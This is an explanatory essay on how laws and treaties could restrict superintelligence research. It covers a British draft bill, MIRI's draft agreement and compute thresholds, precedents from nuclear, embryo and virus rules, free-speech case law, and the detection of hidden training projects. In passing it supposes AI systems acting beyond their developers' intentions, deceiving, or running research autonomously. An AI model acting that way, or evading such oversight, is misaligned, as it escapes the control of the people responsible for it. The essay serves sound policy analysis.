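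Another way to reduce vagueness is to punish people for disobeying a specific order. ControlAI's draft would let the home secretary direct a named developer to stop a specified activity for up to six months if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no rule. Ignoring the direction without a reasonable excuse could lead to two years in prison. The engineers would know exactly what to stop doing, but the government would still have to judge how dangerous the model was, and it could act only if it knew the model existed.

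## Whether forbidden research can be told apart from permitted research

Even with a perfect definition of superintelligence, researchers would not know which experiments to avoid, because nobody builds such a system in one step. Laboratories run thousands of small experiments, mostly on models too weak to be dangerous, and a good result may later be used in a much stronger model. A law on research has to specify which of these experiments are forbidden before anyone knows their results.

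### One result, several uses

Some harmless experiments become dangerous only if somebody deliberately changes them. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that proposed new medicines and penalised molecules likely to be toxic. As an exercise, the researchers reversed the penalty, and within six hours the model had proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. A law could forbid the reversed search and allow the original, even though both use the same software.

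Methods developed for safety research can often be used unchanged to build advanced AI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained models on people's choices between two examples of behaviour. They were working on the safety problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT.

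In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a paper about machine translation. An official reading a proposal for this work would probably have classed it as a narrow, harmless application. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a draft agreement that would restrict research of this kind.

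### What the British draft covers

Alex Sobel told Parliament that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" but that superintelligent AI was different, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. His bill works only if the law can distinguish superintelligent AI from other AI, and ControlAI's draft includes several clauses meant to do this.

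The precursor skills in Clause 5 include independently designing robots that can cause physical harm. A model that designs robotic arms for lifting hospital patients might have this skill, because an arm strong enough to lift a patient can also crush one. The technology must also pose a substantial risk to public safety or national security. That requirement probably excludes the hospital arm, but engineers could be less confident that it excludes a model that designs strong robots of every kind.

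Clause 7(2) connects these precursor skills to the main offence by treating activities designed to materially improve any of them as facilitating superintelligence. The prosecution would therefore not have to prove that anyone wanted a system able to defeat the army. This makes intentional development much easier to prove than the definition of superintelligence alone suggests.

Clause 7(3) rules out good intentions and links to other research as a defence, but only for charges of intentional development. On a charge of recklessness, the court would consider any extra precautions the defendant took, except those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. A laboratory might therefore get no credit for perfectly isolating its test network.

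Clause 13 deals with skills that improve by accident. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions, including requirements on:

- screening training data for material that could improve a precursor skill
- making sure that training does not reward behaviour that contributes to such a skill
- identifying and managing other abilities that could transfer to it because they rely on the same techniques or knowledge.

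The requirement on transfer could restrict most useful AI research if it led to strict precautions against every ability used to break into a computer. Those abilities include programming and planning over many steps, which developers also train into models that write accounting software. To limit the precautions, the draft would require ministers to give Parliament their reasons for concluding that they restrict no more than the threat requires.

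### An agent that works overnight

Clause 6 covers "accelerants", research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. Automated AI research is the only one the draft requires ministers to list. Whether a project counts as automated AI research depends mainly on how people organise the work.

Suppose a university group wants a model that can learn to read chest scans from fewer examples. The group owns 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about as many as a well-funded university lab would have in a cluster, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed agreement. A researcher leaves an AI agent running unattended overnight. The agent chooses training methods, trains small models with them and keeps the best.

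Choosing training methods and testing models are both on the draft's list of AI research activities. The remaining question is whether the agent acts with "material autonomy", which has two conditions. The agent must determine or materially influence the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research. And no person must have specified or approved them in advance of each material stage. (The subsection refers to itself where it should refer to the list of activities, another slip that Parliament could easily correct.)

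| What the researcher does at seven o'clock | Does the agent influence the methods? | Did a person specify or approve them first? | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists 40 combinations of settings for the agent to run | Hardly | Yes | No material autonomy |
| Approves a family of methods and lets the agent choose among them | Yes | Arguably | Unclear |
| Sets only the goal, and at two in the morning the agent invents a method and builds on it | Yes | No | Material autonomy |

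The draft does not define "material stage", so it is unclear how many approvals an overnight run would need. One approval in the evening is enough if the whole night counts as a single stage, but if every new method begins a stage, an agent that tries 40 methods needs 40 approvals, and there is little point in running it overnight. The group could make the agent save its new ideas until morning, which would probably keep the project legal but limit it to about one round of ideas a day.

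The draft is also vague about what counts as approval. For precursor skills, clause 5 disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". Clause 6 has no such exclusion, so a student who woke every 20 minutes and pressed a button without reading anything might keep the project legal.

The group could argue that the offence does not cover it. The draft defines automated AI research as "the objective of enabling" AI systems to carry out AI research to a substantial extent, and the group's objective is to read chest scans with an agent that someone else built. A prosecutor could answer that the group enabled the agent by giving it chips and a goal. Parliament ought to settle whether the offence covers using automated researchers or only building them, because a ban on building them would mainly affect AI companies, while a ban on using them could affect any university department with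 a subscription. It would not help the group much that the scan reader is harmless, since the draft sets no minimum size or ability for the model under study.

### A model that looks for software flaws

A security team might train a model to find flaws in hospital software so that the hospitals can fix them. Clause 5 covers the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems, and a model that only reports suspicious lines of code might not have that ability. But such a model may raise many false alarms, and a good way to confirm a flaw is to exploit it on a test machine. If the team rewards the model for successful break-ins, it is deliberately improving the model's ability to hack, and clause 7(2) would probably apply if the improvement was material.

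The hospitals' consent would make the tests lawful under ordinary computer-crime law, but it would not change what the model had learned. Human supervision would not help much either, because clause 5 depends on what the model *could* do without meaningful human direction, even if the team never lets it try. The university, by contrast, can make its project lawful by having a person approve each stage, since clause 6 depends on how the research is done.

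Leaving out the break-ins would reduce the risk of prosecution, but the team would still have to take the clause 13 precautions against rewarding behaviour that contributes to hacking, which clearly includes finding flaws. The simplest remedy would be to add an authorisation for defensive work, which the draft lacks. Supporters of the draft can fairly reply that the model would be just as useful for attacking hospitals if someone stole it, so any authorisation should depend on how well the team protects it.

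### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), claimed to have an "automated research intern" that, under human direction, completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These are the companies' own measures, and they can't be combined because they count different things.

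The 80% figure is a poor guide to what clause 6 would stop, because a model that writes code to an engineer's specification does research work but need not choose its direction. Much of this work could continue. The work that Claude leads is closer to the offence, depending on what people approve and when. Both companies could probably carry on in the UK by adding approvals, though this would slow their research. OpenAI would have more trouble with its published goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is almost exactly the objective the draft describes.

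The share of AI research done by AI systems may be much larger before any ban starts. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects them to be doing a substantial part of it, and perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. A ban in 2026 would have limited a growing practice, but one starting a few years later might halt most research at the largest laboratories.

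### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement that combines limits on research with limits on the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues designed it for the United States and China to lead, with other countries joining, and they accept that neither government is yet willing to sign it.

The research limits cover four areas:

- training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
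- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. The draft's examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks". Signatories could not conduct, fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

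An international body with a representative from each member country would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prevent. Researchers could ask it for a ruling, a useful procedure that the British draft lacks. The body's director could move the boundary immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would create a security risk. The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, so a scientist in Brazil might have to leave a research field because one of those governments objected.

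The compute limits are much stricter than the thresholds in existing laws:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval needed, using only techniques on an official list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the body grants an exception |
| Above 10²³ FLOP on a model that already exists when the agreement starts | Prohibited, with the same possibility of an exception |

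The household humanoid's control model, at 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would need approval. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the training site and agree in writing before the ten-day run could start. The company would have to show them its code and data, and could not use a training method its own engineers had just invented. If it adapted an existing frontier model instead, it would be limited to less than a quarter of the computation it had planned. The body might grant an exception, as the draft allows for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but housework involves many tasks rather than one "specific task".

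*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, was easier on applicants in that it let a developer treat the agency's silence as approval after 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and defend them mainly with arithmetic. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, the hardware that matches today's 16 chips after four years is:

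16 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 0.2 of an H100

MIRI puts an H100's capacity at three to ten times that of most consumer hardware, so this is roughly the capacity of one home computer. Governments would then have to either stop the research that keeps lowering the capacity needed or monitor people's homes, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Like the earlier estimates for small training runs, this one may be too pessimistic.

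The restrictions probably wouldn't apply to the university group while it worked only on chest scans. If its agent found a method that let *any* model learn from a tenth of the examples, the finding could immediately fall within the restricted area. The draft requires each country to set up a secure way to report such accidental discoveries. This requirement is sensible, but it implies that nobody can sort all research in advance.

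### What researchers object to

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in 2023 that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. Like other critics, he thought the dangers were overstated and feared that such rules would protect large companies from competition. Anyone who agrees with him about the dangers has no reason to accept even a well-drafted ban.

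In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that alignment researchers learn by testing their ideas on capable models, so halting progress would leave them theorising about systems they can't examine. This objection should also trouble people who fear superintelligence. MIRI's draft partly answers it by allowing existing models to keep running and researchers to study them and do limited further training. But Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, and they conclude that nobody should build those systems yet because people might not survive a failed experiment. Belrose and MIRI therefore agree that researchers would learn most from stronger models, but disagree about whether anyone can study them safely.

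Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. Such a strong deterrent would also discourage permitted research wherever the boundary was vague. Scher and colleagues hope the restriction would do negligible damage outside AI but accept that it might have to be "somewhat broad" within the field.

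### Other ways to draw the line

Legislators could exempt safety research, but it often looks like ordinary work to improve a model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that models' scores on many safety tests rise closely with their general ability, so a team could honestly report progress on safety after building a more capable model. The EU's exemption for scientific research already depends on judging a project's purpose, which is similarly uncertain. A narrower exemption, such as one for people who test or examine an existing model without retraining it, would be easier to apply. It would not cover Christiano and Leike's experiment, but it would protect much of the work that helps people understand today's systems.

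Expert bodies could keep a list of forbidden topics, but an unforeseen idea would be legal until the experts noticed it. Under MIRI's list of approved techniques, which applies to runs above 10²² FLOP, a new method would be forbidden until it was added. Inspectors would only have to check whether a method was on the list, not predict what it might do. This is probably the best answer to the problem of unknown results, but harmless inventions would have to wait along with dangerous ones, and someone would have to test each method before adding it.

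Licensing projects would suit the overnight agent better than a criminal offence with an undefined "stage". The university could submit its plan, agree with the authority which methods the agent may try, and stop if a result went beyond the plan. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier research. Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 of them each filed two plans a year and each plan took a reviewer two days. The authority would need about 550 full-time reviewers, which a large government could afford. Finding 550 people able to judge the plans would be harder, because most people with that ability would be doing research themselves.

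Licensing individual researchers would be simpler to administer but less useful. A licence shows that a researcher is qualified and trustworthy, but such a researcher may still get a dangerous result unexpectedly.

Limiting only the scale of training would avoid the need to judge research, but it would miss a lot. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, also at MIRI, of the innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. At the speed MIRI assumes for 16 H100s, the university group would use about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a twelve-hour night, so it would pass 10²¹ FLOP in two nights. Any limit low enough to prevent this would stop university research generally.

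A limit on scale would still slow some research, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and developers need large runs to find out which. It could therefore support a short pause fairly well. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. It also warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. That is a good reason for a longer ban to prioritize restricting automated research, although the British clause on it is not yet clear enough for a university to know whether it may leave an agent running overnight.

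## What earlier laws restricting research did, and what courts allowed

Some earlier laws restricting research have lasted for decades. Each law described below restricted a material, a stage of research, a source of funding or a purpose, and left most related research legal.

| Field | What the rules restrict | Where the line is | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear research (US, from 1946) | Making and owning bomb material, and sharing some information | Enough material, or enough plant capacity, for a bomb | A federal commission, with the FBI investigating violations |
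| Embryo research (UK, from 1990) | Creating, keeping or using human embryos without a licence | 14 days, or an earlier biological sign | A specialist regulator and the criminal courts |
| Virus research (US, from 2014) | Federal money for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous | The expected effect on the virus | The agencies that pay for the work |
| Biological and chemical weapons (treaties of 1972 and 1993) | Developing, making and keeping weapons | Purpose, type and quantity | National governments, plus international inspectors for chemicals |

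### Bomb material and atomic secrets

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the government ownership of all plutonium, enriched uranium and similar material in the country, and compensated the previous owners. It also made a new Atomic Energy Commission the only lawful owner of plants that produced such material, except for research facilities too slow to make enough for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time".

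That exception is much like a compute threshold, because it depends on what the equipment could produce. The invented robot company's thousand chips perform 4.2 × 10²³ operations in ten days, so they would need about six and a half years to reach 10²⁶. A hundred thousand chips would need 24 days. A rule modelled on the 1946 Act could exempt the smaller cluster and cover the larger one. But the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while physics sets a minimum for the plutonium in a bomb.

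Congress protected atomic research. The Atomic Energy Commission had to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research", in amounts too small for a weapon, and take it back from anyone who ignored safety standards or used it in ways they had not disclosed. Researchers did not need the licences that other users needed, and they could legally study atomic weapons even though making them was banned, but the Commission could inspect their work. Anyone whose invention was useful for making bomb material or weapons had to report it, generally within 60 days. MIRI's draft AI agreement would need a similar system for accidental discoveries.

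Congress (1954) replaced the Act with one that let private companies run reactors under licence. Research reactors also needed licences, but the current statute, as published by FindLaw, requires the Commission to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" that safety and security allow.

Congress was much stricter about information. The 1946 Act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission had cleared it for publication. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could be punished by death.

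In 1979 the government tried to enforce the rule against a magazine, The Progressive. The magazine had commissioned a freelance writer, Howard Morland, to write an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and he relied on unclassified sources. The managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy to check the technical details, and the department asked a court to stop publication.

Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster. His main reason was the "disparity of risk". A wrongful injunction would damage press freedom, which a later court could restore, while a wrongful publication might contribute to a nuclear war. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence make the same argument about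 irreversible mistakes. Warren also rejected the claim that the statute was too vague.

The injunction lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. After another paper printed a second letter, the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and the article appeared in November.

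The First Amendment Encyclopedia considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent, but it is a weak one, since a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts and no appeals court ruled on his reasoning. The case is probably more useful as a practical lesson. The government could lock up plutonium, but it could not stop people from working out an idea that others had already had. A reader of Morland's article would still have needed a large industry to build the bomb, whereas someone who downloads a dangerous AI model needs only enough chips to run it, so secrecy is more valuable for AI and a leak is more dangerous.

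### Fourteen days

The UK's limit on embryo research is a clearer success. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bans creating, keeping or using a human embryo in a laboratory without a licence. No licence can allow anyone to keep an embryo after the "primitive streak" appears, a thickened line of cells that shows where the body's axis will form. Because scientists might disagree about when they first saw the streak, the Act treats it as present by the end of 14 days from the mixing of egg and sperm, not counting time in storage.

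The 14-day limit on embryo research came from a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. One biological reason for the number, mentioned in BioNews' *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*, is that an embryo is thought to lose the ability to split into identical twins at about that stage. Warnock also defended the limit as easy to enforce. "Everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records," she said, according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). An inspector can check a laboratory's records for compliance without deciding the moral status of an embryo.

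Parliament left the questions that need judgement to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses each project separately, for up to three years. The HFEA must be satisfied that the work needs embryos and serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as learning why miscarriages happen. Parliament set the outer limit itself, and a scientist who goes past it can be sent to prison for up to ten years.

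For most of its history, the 14-day limit on human embryo research stopped almost nothing, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. Bristows' *Human embryo research* (2023) dates the techniques that made this feasible to 2016. Laboratories now destroy embryos because the law requires it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, and pressure to change the rule has grown. The HFEA has recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The Dutch Health Council recommended the same figure in 2023. The International Society for Stem Cell Research went further in 2021 and replaced its fixed limit with case-by-case review, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021).

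Only Parliament can change the British limit, and in December 2026 the Nuffield Council's *Public dialogue* still described it as in force. British scientists have therefore obeyed the rule for a decade in which it has prevented experiments they wanted to do. That decade is better evidence that scientists will obey a restriction than the earlier quarter-century, when the rule did not limit their work.

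New techniques have caused more problems for the law than researchers disobeying it. The 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but cloning produces one from an egg and a body cell, without sperm. A campaigner argued that cloned embryos were therefore unregulated, and in 2001 the High Court agreed. Parliament hurriedly made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. In *Quintavalle* (2003), the House of Lords decided that the 1990 Act already covered cloned embryos, because Parliament had clearly meant to regulate every live human embryo made outside the body.

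Scientists can now grow "embryo models" from stem cells, which mimic early development without being embryos. The UK's rules don't cover them, apart from a voluntary code published in 2024. The Nuffield Council opposes treating them as embryos, because a similar interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia. It would rather have Parliament name them separately, ban implanting them, and let regulators test lighter rules for everything else. Drafters of AI laws face a similar choice about whether to treat a small distilled model like a large one when it gains abilities that once took an enormous training run.

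### Viruses and the power of the grant

American rules on virus research have been much less stable. In 2011, two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters thought the work would show which natural mutations to watch for. Critics feared that the virus might escape or that somebody might copy the method.

In October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. The National Institutes of Health exempted some projects and ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review for work that might create "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Only a few projects went through that review. A broader policy, published in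 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered the replacement of a federal policy on risky biological research, the day before the policy was to take effect. His executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and violators could lose access to federal grants for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy and missed the deadline. A pause that ends only when officials finish writing rules, like the one Sanders and Casar proposed, could also be prolonged if the rules are late.

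The phrase "gain of function" has been part of the problem. Vaccine makers adapt flu viruses to grow better in eggs, a gain of function that hardly anyone fears. In 2022, researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the mild omicron variant onto the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice. Critics could call this a gain compared with omicron, which had killed none, while the university could call it a loss compared with the original strain, which had killed them all. A law on AI would also need to specify its baseline, because fine-tuning might make a model better at hacking than it was before, yet still worse than models anyone can already download.

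The 2025 order lists seven worrying outcomes, such as changing which species a germ can infect, and covers research that seeks *or achieves* one of them. Research could therefore fall into the forbidden category because of a result the scientists didn't expect.

A narrower American rule has worked with less controversy. Anyone who holds certain dangerous germs needs federal approval for a few specified experiments, such as making a germ resistant to a drug that doctors rely on, if the germ would not acquire that resistance naturally. Because the rule lists the germs and experiments it covers, scientists can usually tell beforehand whether it applies. It also applies regardless of who funds the research. Conditions on government funding are quick to impose and raise fewer constitutional problems, because the government has wide freedom to choose what it funds. But they would do little to restrain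 AI companies that train their largest models with private money.

The history of genetic engineering rules offers a reason to let restrictions expire. In 1974, scientists voluntarily paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and federal guidelines followed. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology* reports that the early fears largely subsided as scientists gained experience, and the government relaxed the guidelines. But that experience came from contained experiments, and people who think there would be no second chance after the first uncontrollable AI would not expect to learn about its risks this way.

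### Weapons defined by their purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars member countries from developing, making or keeping germs or toxins of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes can't justify. It doesn't list forbidden germs or ban research. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but it couldn't justify growing a tonne of it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works in much the same way. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a shell. The convention also limits quantities. A country may hold at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents, for research, medicine, drug-making or protection. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for research or medicine without declaring it.

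A definition based on purpose still applies when a chemist invents a new poison, but purposes are easy to hide. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the 1972 treaty, which has no inspectors. The chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member countries had declared.

A broad purpose test can also lead to odd prosecutions at home. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the law that implements the chemical weapons treaty to charge a woman for smearing irritant chemicals on the door handle of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly and held that it did not cover an ordinary local assault. American judges might read a robot law just as narrowly in the case of an engineer whose robot told a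 harmless lie, but only after the engineer had been prosecuted.

This approach suits armed robots well, because mounting a gun on a machine shows its purpose fairly clearly. The main fear about superintelligence is that a system will do something its developers never intended, so the approach suits it badly.

### Is computer code speech?

The US Constitution's First Amendment protects speech, and American courts have had to decide whether that includes software. In the 1990s the government put export controls on strong encryption, so anyone who wanted to put encryption code on the internet needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued because he wanted to publish a program he had written.

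In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who had challenged the export licensing rules for encryption source code. It held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants lacked adequate safeguards such as access to a court. The ruling never became final, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they could.

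In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A law professor had brought the case because he wanted to post encryption programs for his students. But the court added that the government has more room to regulate what code does than the ideas it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit relied on that distinction to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

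An AI researcher who publishes a new training method, in words or in a short program, would therefore have a strong claim to protection. MIRI's draft agreement would forbid people to publish or teach restricted research, and that ban would probably be the hardest part to defend in an American court. Putting the ban in a treaty would not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties can't override constitutional rights. The government would have to argue, as it did in 1979, that publication threatened grave and immediate harm.

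Model weights are harder to classify than source code. They are billions of numbers that nobody reads as an argument, and the *Bernstein* panel limited its ruling to source code. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, so a developer could argue that publishing them communicates something. A court following *Corley* might accept this and still allow a restriction on publishing weights because of what they can do when run.

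A limit on the size of training runs looks much easier to defend, since it regulates the use of machines and leaves everyone free to discuss the methods. A developer's best argument against it might be *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the creation of information as speech, because training arguably creates information. Courts would probably still uphold a limit that applied to every large run regardless of the model's output. A rule aimed at models that persuade or deceive people would be more vulnerable, because it comes closer to regulating the content of that output.

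### Freedom of research in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights has no separate right to do research. Article 10 protects scientific publication as part of freedom of expression, which governments may limit by law when necessary for purposes such as public safety. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights sided with a researcher whom Swiss courts had forbidden to say that microwaved food was dangerous. The Court was more lenient about restrictions on research itself in *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015). It upheld an Italian ban on donating embryos to science and gave governments wide discretion on a moral question that divides Europe. The applicant was a would-be donor, so the Court did not have to decide what rights a scientist could claim.

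A Dutch dispute was closer to the problem AI researchers might face. The government told Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret teams, that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and got the licence. In 2013 a Dutch court upheld the requirement and rejected his argument that the work was exempt as basic research. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether such work needs a licence.

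Germany protects research more strongly. Article 5(3) of its constitution declares research free and, unlike the articles on many other rights, does not let parliament limit it by ordinary law. A restriction must be proportionate and protect something else the constitution protects, such as life or health.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has upheld laws that regulate research. In 1978 it upheld a law in Hesse under which university researchers were expected to report results that could seriously endanger people if misused, though it interpreted the law narrowly. In 2010 it upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms, accepting that parliament may act while the long-term risks are still uncertain. Reporting duties and licences for dangerous AI research would therefore have a good chance of being upheld in Germany. A complete ban would be harder to justify, because the court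 would ask whether a licence could protect people just as well.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI and robots

The nuclear and embryo rules both control physical things, which a laboratory can't download. Advanced chips and robot bodies are also physical, although a determined engineer can build a robot body from ordinary motors. Trained models and training methods can be downloaded, and once they are public they are more like Morland's article. This favours laws that regulate large training runs and protect the resulting models over laws that try to keep ideas secret.

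The embryo limit also has a stable unit. Fourteen days of growth produces the same stage of development today as it did in 1990, but the AI system that 10²⁵ operations can produce changes over time. Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that Warnock's number did not measure harm precisely either, and that people accepted it because they could check it. That is a fair defence of an arbitrary line, but not of one that Parliament would have to keep redrawing. A limit on a robot's grip strength would be more stable, because a given grip will hurt a child's arm as much in 2040 as it does now.

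Opponents of a ban can argue that the embryo rule lasted because it hindered so little research. Few scientists worked on embryos, and for 25 years none could reach the limit. A pause on frontier training would immediately affect some of the world's richest companies, which would have strong reasons to fight it in court or move the work abroad.

The same history also supports legislating early. Parliament set its limit before anyone could cross it, so nobody's laboratory or career depended on doing so. A ban on superintelligence would have the same advantage if its boundary were well beyond current systems. The Sanders and Casar bill loses much of this advantage because it also covers precursor traits that some current models may already have.

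Successful restrictions also gave scientists a lawful way to do most of what they wanted. Nuclear researchers could get small amounts of nuclear material, and embryologists could get licences to grow embryos for two weeks. MIRI's draft similarly gives developers a lawful way to do small and medium training runs. The British AI draft offers less because it does not provide for authorising defensive work.

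The agreement that germ warfare is wrong is harder to reproduce for AI. Hardly any government defends germ warfare in public, and many generals doubted that it was useful. But the AI skills people fear, such as planning, programming and persuasion, are the ones customers pay for.

The embryo Act is a better model than the Atomic Energy Act for regulating household humanoid robots. A regulator could license each series of home trials, and the statute could limit the force a robot may use near people, which an inspector could check with a gauge. The limit would not cover other dangerous behavior a robot might learn, such as leaving the gas on.

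## Whether violations could be detected and stopped

Officials enforcing a limit on AI development may first have to find the project. They don't have this problem when they check an embryo laboratory's records or press a gauge against a robot's hand, because they already know where to go. How hard an AI project is to find depends mainly on how many chips it needs.

### What an enforcer could see

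Advanced AI chips come from very few companies. Nvidia designs many of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes their key components, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that TSMC depends on. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories make all the main processors in these chips. Inspectors could count the chips leaving those factories, which would be much easier than searching for them later.

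Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher compares the electricity use of one H100 to that of an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a sizeable town. The electricity supplier knows about such a site, and the owner has often announced it to advertise the jobs it will create.

Cloud companies know who rents their computers. In a Commons debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the MP Chi Onwurah cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. Their billing records would cover much of Britain's rented computing, though the estimate includes ordinary business software as well as AI.

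Staff could report a secret project. Scher counts 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, and perhaps 100,000 people including hardware firms and others. If each person on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure within the year, while one with ten people would have less than a 10% chance. A government that punishes informers can probably keep a project secret for longer than these figures suggest. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed thousands of people for years before defectors revealed its scale.

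Published papers show who is working on what, and a sudden stop in publication can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. A similar stop would be a weaker clue in AI, because companies already keep many of their methods secret.

### Frontier laboratories and robotics laboratories

The largest AI computers have few owners. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in its sample in 2025. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. The largest machine, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts of power, and companies have built bigger sites since.

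A robotics laboratory can manage with far less computing power. Training OpenVLA took 21,500 chip-hours, or two weeks on 64 chips, which use about as much electricity as a long street of houses. The hypothetical household company rents a thousand chips for ten days, so it would not stand out among its cloud provider's customers. It could also do the same run in about 20 months on 16 H100s, the number that MIRI's draft agreement lets people keep without monitoring.

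### What would stay out of sight

A new algorithm is hard to detect because it may exist only in a few people's heads and a short file of code. Small experiments are nearly as hard to detect, and Barnett's study suggests that many important innovations start as small experiments. Records of chip sales don't help detect work on chips installed years ago. If a data centre switches from running models for customers to post-training one, its owner and address stay the same, and its electricity bill may barely change.

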